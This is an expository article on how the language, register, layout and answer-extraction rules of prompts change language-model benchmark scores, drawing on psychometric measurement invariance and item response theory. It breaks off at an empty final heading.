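# How Prompt Language and Register Affect Language Model Evaluation Scores

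## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The score is usually the share of questions the model got right. Someone, usually a researcher writing in plain English, has to add instructions to each question. The same instructions could be written in Spanish, Latin or clipped notes, or generated by another program. Researchers in this area study how models' behaviour and scores change with the wording, and whether a lower score means that the model did worse at the task or that the measurement went wrong.

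Even in English, benchmark prompts have no standard wording. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four software libraries set up GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. One library ends its prompt with a cue to think step by step, and two others require a last line of the form "Answer: $LETTER". Only some include a general instruction to be a helpful assistant. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one model, gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. However, a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by a similar amount.

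Epoch AI thinks the prompt typically matters little for current reasoning models on simple tests like this one, but much more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Factors unrelated to language also affect scores. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that as many as 6% of tasks in its runs of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

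### The parts of a benchmark run

A benchmark run starts from an item, which is a question and its correct answer. The evaluator normally writes the user message, which holds the question and sometimes further instructions, and may also write a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that come before the user message. In a commercial product, the company writes the system prompt and the customer writes the user message. A chat template joins these pieces into one long string, using a fixed pattern of markers to show where each begins. This pattern differs between model families. The model continues the string, and its continuation is the output.

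*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, most of them from local school, university and licensing exams. The system prompt is in English, even when the question is in another language, such as Amharic. It names the country the question comes from, allows the model to reason first, and requires the chosen letter inside an answer tag (a pair of markers like those in web page code). The user message contains the question, four options labelled A to D, and the cue "Answer:".

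The next step is answer extraction, in which a program picks the final answer out of the output. Romanou and colleagues first accepted only a letter inside a well-formed tag and gave every other reply zero. After looking at how the models replied, they added a more lenient procedure that also accepts a letter with extra text inside the tag, a bare letter, a letter followed by punctuation and text, or an explicit phrase such as "Answer is B". Replies that fit none of these still score zero. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. The researchers average the accuracies for each language to get the overall figure, so a language with 300 questions counts as much as one with 20,000.

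Chat products add a system prompt that their users never see, which makes them a different test setting from the programming interface (API) that most evaluators use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions by both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. They then added publicly circulating versions of the hidden system prompts to the API requests. With these prompts, repeated API runs of the same item agreed 95.4% of the time, down from 97.2% without them and close to the chat products' 94.8%. The average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. These averages exceed 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap and cover fewer systems. Wang and colleagues could not confirm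 that both routes led to the same version of each model, and the circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date. Even so, the result is a reason not to attribute every difference between two settings to the system prompt.

### How an output becomes a score

Deciding whether an answer is right is hard because the same answer can be written in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls this the "Key Problem" and explains that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Evaluators mostly work around it by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each answer option, matching patterns in its output, or using a second model as a grader.

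Under the first method the model writes nothing. The evaluator reads off how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt, and the most probable option counts as its answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, gives the usual formula. For a prompt x and an option y made of the pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, the score of the option is

log p(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

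This method always yields an answer, but wording can still affect the score in two ways. The prompt x includes the system prompt, so rewording the system prompt can change every probability in the sum. A longer option also adds more negative terms to the sum, which puts it at a disadvantage unless the evaluator corrects for length.

The question's layout also affects the score. Biderman and colleagues scored several older models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two formats. In one, the evaluator scores the text of each option without showing the model a list, and in the other, the prompt lists the options by letter. Listing the options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, so neither format is neutral.

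According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probability scoring is more common for models trained only on raw text, while exact matching of a written answer is standard for models trained to follow instructions. Many commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities that probability scoring requires.

Evaluations usually extract written answers by pattern matching. MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, looks for the English words "answer is" followed by a letter, as *ABCD* (2026) describes, so a reply ending "la respuesta es B" does not match. Even in English, match rates vary by model. Using a very similar pattern, *ABCD* found a match in over 95% of outputs for most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. When nothing matches, MMLU-Pro picks an option at random, while many other evaluations mark the reply wrong. For GSM8K, a set of school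 arithmetic problems, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tries "The answer is" plus a number, then a number after an equals sign, then the last number if a concluding phrase comes before it. A manual check of 200 replies found 98.5% of the extractions correct, so careful patterns can work well on the kinds of replies they were designed for.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pattern used to extract answers can change how models rank. Jo and colleagues scored five reasoning models on the knowledge test MMLU with several extraction rules. Under a strict rule, Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Under a looser version of that rule, the 14B model came first of the three and the 8B model last. When they instead gave each model its own reasoning back and asked for a short final answer,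 the larger models scored higher, with 87.1% for the 32B model, 85.0% for the 14B and 83.3% for the 8B.

If a reply is marked wrong whenever the extractor fails to find its answer, the score is the share of items the model solves multiplied by the share of those solutions that the extractor finds. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems under either of two system prompts, but under the second it writes "Respuesta:" instead of the required "Answer:" in 20 of its correct replies. The score falls from 90% to 70%, even though the model solves just as many problems. Part of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from extraction failures like these.

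An LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers, handles paraphrase better. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Such a judge can in principle accept an answer in any language it handles. But the judge's own prompt is also written in a particular language, and the language, length or tone of a reply could influence its verdict. Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can have a sizeable effect on the score.

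*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses the second model more narrowly, only to identify the reply's final answer, with instructions not to solve the question. A program then compares that answer with the key. The paper reports replies with no clear answer, or with several conflicting ones, through a separate statistic, the valid answer rate. This seems better than silently counting them as errors, because readers can see whether a change of wording damaged the answers or only their format.

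### Where the wording can change, and how

Researchers can change the language of the system prompt, the task instruction (which may be in the system prompt or the user message), the question, or the required answer. Each change tests something different. Translating the question tests whether the model can read the language, but may also accidentally make the item easier or harder. Translating only the system prompt leaves the item unchanged. Requiring an answer in Swahili tests writing as well as knowledge, and makes the extractor more likely to fail. A study that changes all of these together can show that language affects the score, but can't show which change was responsible.

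A prompt can also change in language, dialect (such as Indian or African American English), tone (such as politeness or urgency) or register. A register is a variety of language tied to a social situation or purpose, such as formal, imperative or telegraphic style. An invented register is a style made up for a purpose that few if any people use naturally, such as clipped "caveman" English or a shorthand full of symbols. A constructed language is a whole language that people designed, such as Esperanto, Lojban or Toki Pona.

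Machine-generated wording comes from a language model or an automatic search. Some searches produce an autoprompt, a string that steers a model but that people can hardly read. Each wording of the same task is a prompt variant. A rewording is meaning-preserving if it leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged. Researchers have to check this, because a translation or an abbreviation can easily lose a condition.

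### Tokens and perplexity

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 100,000 to 260,000 entries. The developer builds this vocabulary from a large sample of text by merging sequences that often occur together. A common English word therefore becomes one token, while a word from a language that is rare in the sample stays in several short pieces, sometimes single bytes.

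OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives token counts in 20 languages for a one-sentence greeting in which the model introduces itself. Some of these counts are below, alongside those for OpenAI's previous tokeniser.

| Language | Previous tokeniser | GPT-4o's tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Spanish | 29 | 26 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

Telugu has tens of millions of speakers, so "rare" here means rare in the training text. The sentence took nearly six times as many tokens in Telugu as in English under the old tokeniser, and still takes almost twice as many under the new one. The gap is much larger for some languages. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on translated sentences with GPT-5's tokeniser, which GPT-4o also uses. English needs 1.22 tokens per word, Zulu 2.75 and Amharic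 8.97. Amharic therefore needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English, but only about 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4 tokeniser, so the penalty depends on both the language and the tokeniser.

A tokeniser can also split words into many tokens for reasons other than a language's rarity in its training text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes an English–Nepali tokeniser that stayed near 4.4 tokens per Nepali word however much Nepali text its makers added, because a common preprocessing rule was splitting words at every vowel sign.

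*The Token Tax* (2025) fitted 50 regressions, one for each combination of ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility (the number of tokens per word) rose in all 50, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. It is still hard to tell whether the extra tokens make a model less accurate because, as the paper acknowledges, languages with high fertility also have little training data, which could explain much of the pattern.

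Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N it is

exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Ordinary English prose tends to have low perplexity and random letters high perplexity. Researchers use perplexity to test whether unfamiliar wording, apart from its meaning, goes with worse answers. Comparisons between languages need care because the number of tokens, N, depends on the tokeniser. If two translations have log-probabilities that each sum to −72, but one has 24 tokens and the other has 45, the first has a perplexity of about 20 and the second about 5, even though the model assigns both texts the same total probability.

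### One question under five system prompts

The following example is hypothetical. The user message, which stays in English throughout, is "A print shop packs 25 boxes of 60 cards each and sells 250 cards. How many cards are left?" The correct answer is 1,250. The extractor accepts a number after "Answer:", treats a comma as a thousands separator, and counts anything else as wrong.

| Variant | System prompt |
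|---|---|
| Plain English | Solve the problem step by step and write the final number on the last line, after the word Answer: |
| Spanish | Resuelve el problema paso a paso y escribe el número final en la última línea, después de la palabra Answer: |
| Latin | Problema gradatim solve et numerum quaesitum in ultimo versu scribe, post verbum Answer: |
| Telegraphic | Solve stepwise. Final number last line, after Answer: |
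| Gibberish | Vorp telnik asu gredda, mil fonter obbe krisp tal zuvenn. |

The plain English prompt is the baseline. It is a more natural choice than the others only because the extractor's author probably had replies to similar prompts in mind.

The Spanish prompt keeps the item, the correct answer and the meaning of the instruction the same, but it may change the language of the reply. A model that switches to Spanish might translate the keyword as "Respuesta:", or keep the keyword but write 1,250 as 1.250, which the extractor would parse as one and a quarter. An LLM judge would probably accept either reply.

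The Latin prompt also keeps the same item and instruction, provided the Latin is correct, which few researchers could check without help. Latin has a long written record, but modern instructions in it are scarce, so the prompt is likely to have higher perplexity and use more tokens per word. A model might misread "gradatim" (step by step) and skip the working. It might also solve the problem correctly but answer in Roman numerals, writing MCCL where the scorer expects 1250, and be marked wrong.

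The telegraphic version is still a complete request, and its language and vocabulary stay close to the baseline. Its length and register both change, so a difference in score would not show which of them mattered. The model might copy the clipped style and write out less of its working, which could lower its accuracy on problems longer than this one.

The gibberish prompt keeps only the item and its answer. Because it drops the instruction, it doesn't preserve the original meaning, and its score measures how the model does with a meaningless preamble and no format to follow. A correct reply that ends "so 1,250 cards are left" would score zero. The evaluator could fix the comparison by moving the format instruction into the user message for all five variants. The gibberish variant's system prompt would then contain only gibberish, and a drop in the score would be easier to interpret.

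## When two scores can be compared

Developers of exams and psychological questionnaires had to deal with this problem long before language models existed. If pupils in France take a mathematics test in French and pupils in Japan take it in Japanese, a difference between the averages could come from the pupils or from the translation. To compare the averages, the developers need measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the measured ability in the same way in every version. If X is the response to an item, θ (theta) the test-taker's ability and v the version, the condition is

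P(X | θ, v) = P(X | θ).

Scores from two versions of a test can be compared when test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of a correct answer on either version. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which examines tests of social bias in language models, applies this condition to translated benchmarks.

A new system prompt also creates a new version of a benchmark, even if the questions stay the same. Evaluators can compare a model's answers across versions item by item, because the model can take each version without any memory of the others, whereas a pupil who has taken the French version remembers the questions.

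### Levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test for invariance in steps. They use factor analysis, which explains people's responses to many items by a small number of underlying traits, called factors. For a test of a single trait, the response to an item is

response = intercept + loading × trait + residual.

An item's loading is the effect of the trait on the item, and its intercept is the expected response of someone with an average level of the trait. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains both terms in its analysis of a depression questionnaire.

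Configural invariance, the least demanding level, requires that the same items measure the same factors in every version. Suppose scores on an English arithmetic test depended only on arithmetic, but scores on the Latin version also depended on a separate skill in Latin. Configural invariance would fail, and comparing total scores would be meaningless.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. An item violates this requirement if strong models outperform weak ones on the English version but all of them have to guess on an ambiguous translation. According to *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, metric invariance is enough to compare correlations between factors across groups.

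Comparing averages requires at least scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts, according to *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*. For a benchmark, this means that each item is equally difficult in both versions for models of equal ability. A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires equal residual variance. Most studies skip it because it doesn't affect how differences in averages are interpreted, as *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* notes.

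### Items that shift between versions

When scalar invariance fails, some items show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that they are harder in one version than in another for test-takers of equal ability. DIF excludes any change in difficulty that all items share, so if every item becomes slightly harder in Swahili and one becomes much harder, only that item's extra difficulty counts as DIF.

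Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for DIF in two translated benchmarks, with about 100 language models in the role of the pupils. MGSM has 250 school arithmetic problems in each of 11 languages, and their sample of Global MMLU has 400 knowledge questions in each of seven. They used item response theory, a family of models for right-or-wrong answers. The fullest version they fitted gives the chance of a correct answer as

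P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones), and c is the chance that a very weak model gets it right. Discrimination corresponds roughly to the loading above, and difficulty to the intercept.

Dhar and colleagues measured agreement between languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language puts the items in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. On MGSM it was 0.52 for difficulty, 0.41 for guessing and only 0.18 for discrimination. Discrimination is hard to estimate from a hundred models. But when the researchers split the models in half and fitted each half separately, the estimates within a language agreed strongly, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

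Finding the individual items that shift requires first removing the overall effect of each language. The quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages served as anchors for aligning the English scale with the other language's scale, and the remaining items were then tested. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. For Swahili MMLU, the figure was 69%. Among the items that differed significantly, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 38 percentage points.

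These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the most stable items. If no anchor shifted, the share for the whole of MGSM would be about 36%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might handle the translations better. These results also come from benchmarks with translated questions. Translating only a system prompt would probably cause less DIF, but it could still cause some. For instance, an instruction that makes a model skip its working would lower scores on long problems more than on short ones.

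### Guidelines for adapting tests

Statistical checks are only part of adapting a test. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), written for tests taken by people, contains 18 guidelines: three on preconditions, five on test development, four on confirmation, two on administration, two on scoring and interpretation, and two on documentation.

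Evaluators could organise work on prompts in much the same way. Before translating a system prompt, they would decide which ability the score should reflect. During development, bilingual readers would check that the translation had kept every condition, and a small pilot would show whether the extractor could read the models' answers. Evaluators would then collect data to confirm that the items behaved similarly in both versions.

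The effects of how a test is administered are easy to overlook. A limit of 500 output tokens, for example, gives a model less room to reason in Telugu than in English, because Telugu needs more tokens for the same content. To support a comparison between languages, the scoring rules would have to accept each language's ways of writing numbers, and the documentation would include the full text of every prompt so that others could look for mistakes.

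### A model of prompt effects

A simple extension of item response theory shows what a prompt can do to a set of scores. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance and log-odds of 1.39 to an 80% chance. For model m, item i and prompt p,

log[P / (1 − P)] = θₘ − bᵢ + γₚ + δₚᵢ + λₘₚ.

The first two terms are the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The prompt effect γₚ (gamma) makes every item easier or harder by the same amount for every model. The prompt-by-item effect δₚᵢ (delta) changes the difficulty of particular items for all models; this is DIF between prompts. The model-by-prompt interaction λₘₚ (lambda) affects some models more than others, or in the opposite direction. These last three terms are zero for the baseline prompt, which here is plain English.

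If there is no interaction, changing the prompt does not change which model has the higher expected score. Under any one prompt, γₚ and δₚᵢ are then the same for both models on each item, so the model with the higher ability is more likely to answer each item correctly and has a higher expected score. This is true even if half the items show DIF.

A prompt can greatly change the percentage-point gap between two models' scores even when it shifts both models' log-odds of a correct answer equally. Suppose that two models score 95% and 90% on items of equal difficulty, and a prompt lowers the log-odds by 2 for both. They now score about 72% and 55%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 17 because scores near 100% have little room to differ. A change in the gap is therefore weak evidence that a prompt favours one model.

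Prompt-by-item effects matter more when evaluators look at only part of a benchmark. A prompt that makes only the geometry questions harder would lower every model's geometry score, and evaluators could mistake this for a weakness in geometry.

An interaction can reverse a ranking. If model A is more able than model B, B still scores higher than A when λ for B exceeds λ for A by more than the difference in their abilities.

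### A worked example

In this invented example, models A and B answer the same questions under three system prompts. We assume that all questions are equally difficult so that we can read the log-odds directly from the scores.

| System prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Log-odds of A | Log-odds of B | A minus B, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 75% | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Latin | 70% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
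| Compressed register | 60% | 68% | 0.41 | 0.75 | −0.35 |

Under Latin, A loses 0.54 and B loses 0.48. The prompt effect is the average, −0.51, which leaves an interaction of 0.03 in each direction. With the prompt effect alone, A would have scored 70.6% and B 64.3%, so the interaction changes each model's score by less than a percentage point. A is ahead under both prompts, so an evaluator can use either one to find out which model is better. But comparing scores across the two prompts would be a mistake, because A's 70% under Latin is lower than B's 75% under English.

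Under the compressed register, A's score drops by 0.98 and B's by only 0.34. The average change is −0.66, so the interaction is −0.32 for A and +0.32 for B. The difference of 0.64 is more than twice A's original lead of 0.29, so B now scores higher. Which model is better therefore depends on the prompt.

Only experiments can show how often real prompts behave like the Latin one and how often they behave like the compressed register. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that paraphrasing questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, ranked types of rewording for each model by how much they reduced the number of correct answers. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.77, which suggests that much of the effect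 is common to all the models.

The language of a test can affect models differently even where prompt wording has no detectable effect. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test of whether models understand implied meaning, compared four models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba with one each from Google and Meta. The effect of the test language depended on the models' origin, and this interaction remained significant whichever of the six models was excluded. The three prompt variants showed no overall effect on accuracy and no interaction with language or origin. However, six models is a small sample, and grouping them by origin could hide an interaction that affects only one model.

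Training is a likely source of interactions between model and prompt. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a benchmark such as MMLU may not measure the same thing in two models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. If a model was trained on thousands of questions in one format, its score may fall more than other models' scores when the format changes. The paper accepts that leaderboards are useful for ranking models on a dataset, but argues that treating the scores as true measurements requires more evidence.

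### Telling a prompt effect from noise

A difference between two scores may also be due to chance. Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions with English prompts and again with Latin prompts. It gets 40 questions right only with the English prompts and 25 right only with the Latin ones. The other 435 results are the same. Accuracy is therefore 15 questions, or 3 percentage points, lower with the Latin prompts.

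Because both prompts use the same questions, only the flips carry information about the difference. With 40 flips one way, 25 the other and N = 500, the standard error is

√(40 + 25 − (40 − 25)² / N) / N ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 6 points to a gain of about a tenth of a point, so the evidence for a real drop is suggestive but not conclusive. The pairing helps a lot. If the model had scored 80% and 77% on two separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error would have been 2.6 points.

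Researchers often use the McNemar test to check whether the numbers of flips in the two directions differ by more than chance would explain. Here the statistic is (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46, which gives a p-value of about 0.06.

A McNemar p-value above 0.05 can be compatible with a real drop in score, but *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) treats it as a sign that a model's decisions are invariant between prompt languages. By that rule, the 3-point drop above would count as invariance, although the data are compatible with a drop of 6 points. With fewer questions, even larger drops would count as invariance.

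The McNemar test also doesn't measure how many answers change. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) set out to measure how often models change their answers when a question's wording changes slightly, and reports p-values above 0.1 for every comparison. But if 100 answers flipped from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right, the test would show no difference. A study of consistency also needs to report the number of flips.

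Some answers flip between right and wrong even when the prompt stays the same, because most models choose their words partly at random. *Lost in Translation* notes that, as far as its authors know, earlier studies of bias across languages do not report how much results differ when the same procedure is repeated in the same language. The remedy is to run each prompt at least twice and count the flips between identical runs.

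Suppose 30 answers flip between two English runs and 34 between two Latin runs. An average of 32 answers then flip without any change of wording, compared with 65 when the prompt changes. If an item's chance of a correct answer is p₁ under English and p₂ under Latin, and the runs are independent, the expected number of extra flips per item is (p₁ − p₂)². Here there are 33 extra flips across 500 items, or 0.066 per item, and the square root of 0.066 is about 0.26. The typical item's chance of a correct answer therefore moved up or down by about 26 percentage points, while the average score fell by only 3 points.

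The standard error of 1.6 points already includes this kind of item-by-item luck, so adding it separately would count it twice. The standard error leaves out anything that raises or lowers a whole run's score, such as a software fault or an unannounced update to the model. If such disturbances shift each run's accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference becomes √(1.6² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.1 points, and the 3-point drop looks much less convincing. Running the two prompts several times in alternating order would show whether these disturbances are present.

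Trying many prompts can produce false positives. Among 20 prompts with no real effect, about one will reach p < 0.05 by chance. Dhar and colleagues corrected for this when they tested hundreds of items. Trying many prompts can also lower worst-case scores. Thakur and colleagues found that Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of arithmetic problems in their original wording but only 38.2% in every rewording they tried. The second figure counts a problem as failed if the model misses any of its rewordings, which averaged about 20 per problem across their benchmarks, so it doesn't describe accuracy under any particular wording.

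An interaction, where a change of register affects two models differently, needs its own test. In the worked example, A lost 20 points under the compressed register and B lost 7, a difference of 13. Suppose each model answered 500 questions. For A, 120 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. For B, 60 changed from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. If the changes in the two models' answers are independent, the standard error of the 13-point difference is about 2.8 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

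### Whether reading an odd prompt is part of the ability

One could argue that the drop in scores under Latin is a finding about the model, although it has so far looked like a flaw in the measurement. Reading Latin or clipped notes is an ability, and a model that can't follow instructions in Latin is worse in that respect than one that can.

When a model does worse by the same amount on every item, we can't tell from scores alone whether the cause is a prompt effect or lower ability under that prompt, because only the sum of the terms affects the chance of a correct answer. Dhar and colleagues describe the same difficulty when they explain that matching models on ability across languages is ill-defined, since language itself affects how well a model performs.

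Whether two scores can be compared depends on what they are supposed to represent. In testing, the construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure. Differences between scores that come from the construct are called construct-relevant variance, and differences from any other source are called construct-irrelevant variance. If a mathematics exam is much longer than the exams pupils in one country are used to, tiredness may lower their scores. That part of the difference is construct-irrelevant because the exam is meant to measure mathematics, though it would be relevant in a test of stamina.

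The objection is therefore right about some scores. Failures to understand Latin belong in a score for how well models follow instructions in many languages, but not in one labeled "arithmetic". A reader who takes A's drop from 80% to 70% as a loss of arithmetic ability will be misled. Similarly, a company that writes its prompts in compressed notes has good reason to prefer B, but B's lead doesn't show that it is better at arithmetic.

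The objection also applies to English. An arithmetic test with English instructions also measures English reading, which goes unnoticed only because most of the models read English well. A prompt effect that is the same for all the models being compared makes the test harder without giving any of them an advantage. The construct-irrelevant variance comes mainly from the interaction between prompt and model, which is one reason to test for that interaction separately.

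Statistical tests can show that an item has shifted, but not whether the shift is irrelevant to what the test measures. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict differential item functioning (DIF) from the text of 42,180 items in school tests of English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose, so deleting every item with DIF would have removed part of what the tests were meant to measure.

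For prompts, the evaluator can check more directly by asking the model to restate the Latin instruction in English before it sees any problems. If the model gets the instruction wrong, poor reading of Latin probably explains at least part of the drop. If it restates the instruction correctly and still solves fewer problems, the cause is more likely something else, such as shorter working or answers that the extractor fails to recognise.

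## Experiments that reword prompts in the same language

The simplest way to test the effect of wording is to keep the prompt in English and change only its phrasing or layout. The models in these experiments read English well, so a drop in the score can't come from poor English. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 found very large effects, but later researchers have disagreed about how much of the effect came from the models and how much from the scoring.

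### Early results on formatting and instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats by varying the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the characters after each label, the spacing between fields, and the numbering style of options. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with a few solved examples in every prompt, and measured the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

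With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Rankings also changed with format. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points under another. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the effect is a model-by-prompt interaction and not just a change in difficulty for every model.

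Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the task instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 5,000 versions of the instructions for 25 tasks, and an annotator removed the 10–16% that were incoherent or asked for something else. Up to 16 open models then answered 100 questions under each remaining version. (The full study, with smaller experiments on hand-written instructions and OpenAI models, covered 39 tasks and 20 models.) Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

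The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how similar the model rankings were across instructions. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on simple word puzzles and between 0.63 and 0.87 on harder reasoning tasks. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions produced mostly opposite rankings. Some such pairs would probably occur by chance, because 200 instructions make 19,900 pairs, and a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five points. But the instructions led to significantly different performance in 21 of the 25 tasks, so chance is not the whole explanation.

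These results come from older models, most of them small by current standards. The scoring was also strict. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on the reasoning tasks. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the answer options, and found even larger spreads when they instead matched the start of the written reply.

### Rewording the questions

Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions but not the instructions. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and kept the answer options and their order the same. They asked 34 models to reply with an option's number and counted the most probable token as the answer. On average, models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70–85% of the questions.

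The researchers assembled 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, using either the original wording or one of the paraphrases for each question. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original benchmark than on these mixed versions, five had an original score within the middle half of the range of mixed-version scores, and one scored higher on the mixed versions.

These counts give the direction of the effect but not its size. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so lucky and unlucky wordings largely cancel out. If a fifth of a model's answers depended on the wording, with even odds of being right, the scores of the random versions would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. A drop of half a point would then put the original above nearly all of them. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. The original scores average about 55% when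 questions are weighted equally and 59% when benchmarks are, so the typical loss was probably between one and five points.

A stable score is not always a good sign either. Six of the 34 models averaged about 24%, roughly what they would score by always choosing the same option, and rewording can't lower a score like that much. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that changed their answers least tended to be less accurate, while among larger models they tended to be more accurate.

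The rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Mizrahi and colleagues found more reshuffling, but they reworded the instruction, which applies to every question at once, so a wording that confuses a model lowers its whole score. Rewording the questions themselves helps on some and hurts on others, so the effects tend to offset each other. The 34 models also ranged in average accuracy from 24% to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart to swap places.

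### Memorisation as an explanation

Benchmark questions are public, and many end up in training data. A model might therefore use the exact words of a question to recall its answer, and a paraphrase would remove that cue. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the drops. If they are right, older benchmarks should show more drops because they have had longer to spread through training data.

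The researchers compared each benchmark's release date with the number of models that did worse on the paraphrases. The correlation was −0.33, which is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. With only six benchmarks, it would have to reach about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. All the benchmarks also appeared between 2017 and 2020, before the models did, so every model could have been trained on all of them.

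The researchers also paraphrased a sample of questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which developers often use openly to train models. Answers to these questions varied in much the same way as answers to the test questions. This is weak evidence against memorisation. If memorisation were the main cause, one might expect paraphrasing to affect answers to the training questions more, although models may have seen the test questions just as often.

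Bad paraphrases would lower scores even if no model had memorised anything. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", but a question about which animal is not a mammal needs its negation. HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, gives the start of a story and asks for the right continuation, so a paraphrase that adds its own ending could point to a wrong option. Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases mainly through their effects on the models' answers and left manual checks for later. A better test of memorisation would be to paraphrase newly written, unpublished questions in the same way. Models can't have memorised those questions, so a similar drop in scores would point to a different cause.

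### Best and worst wordings

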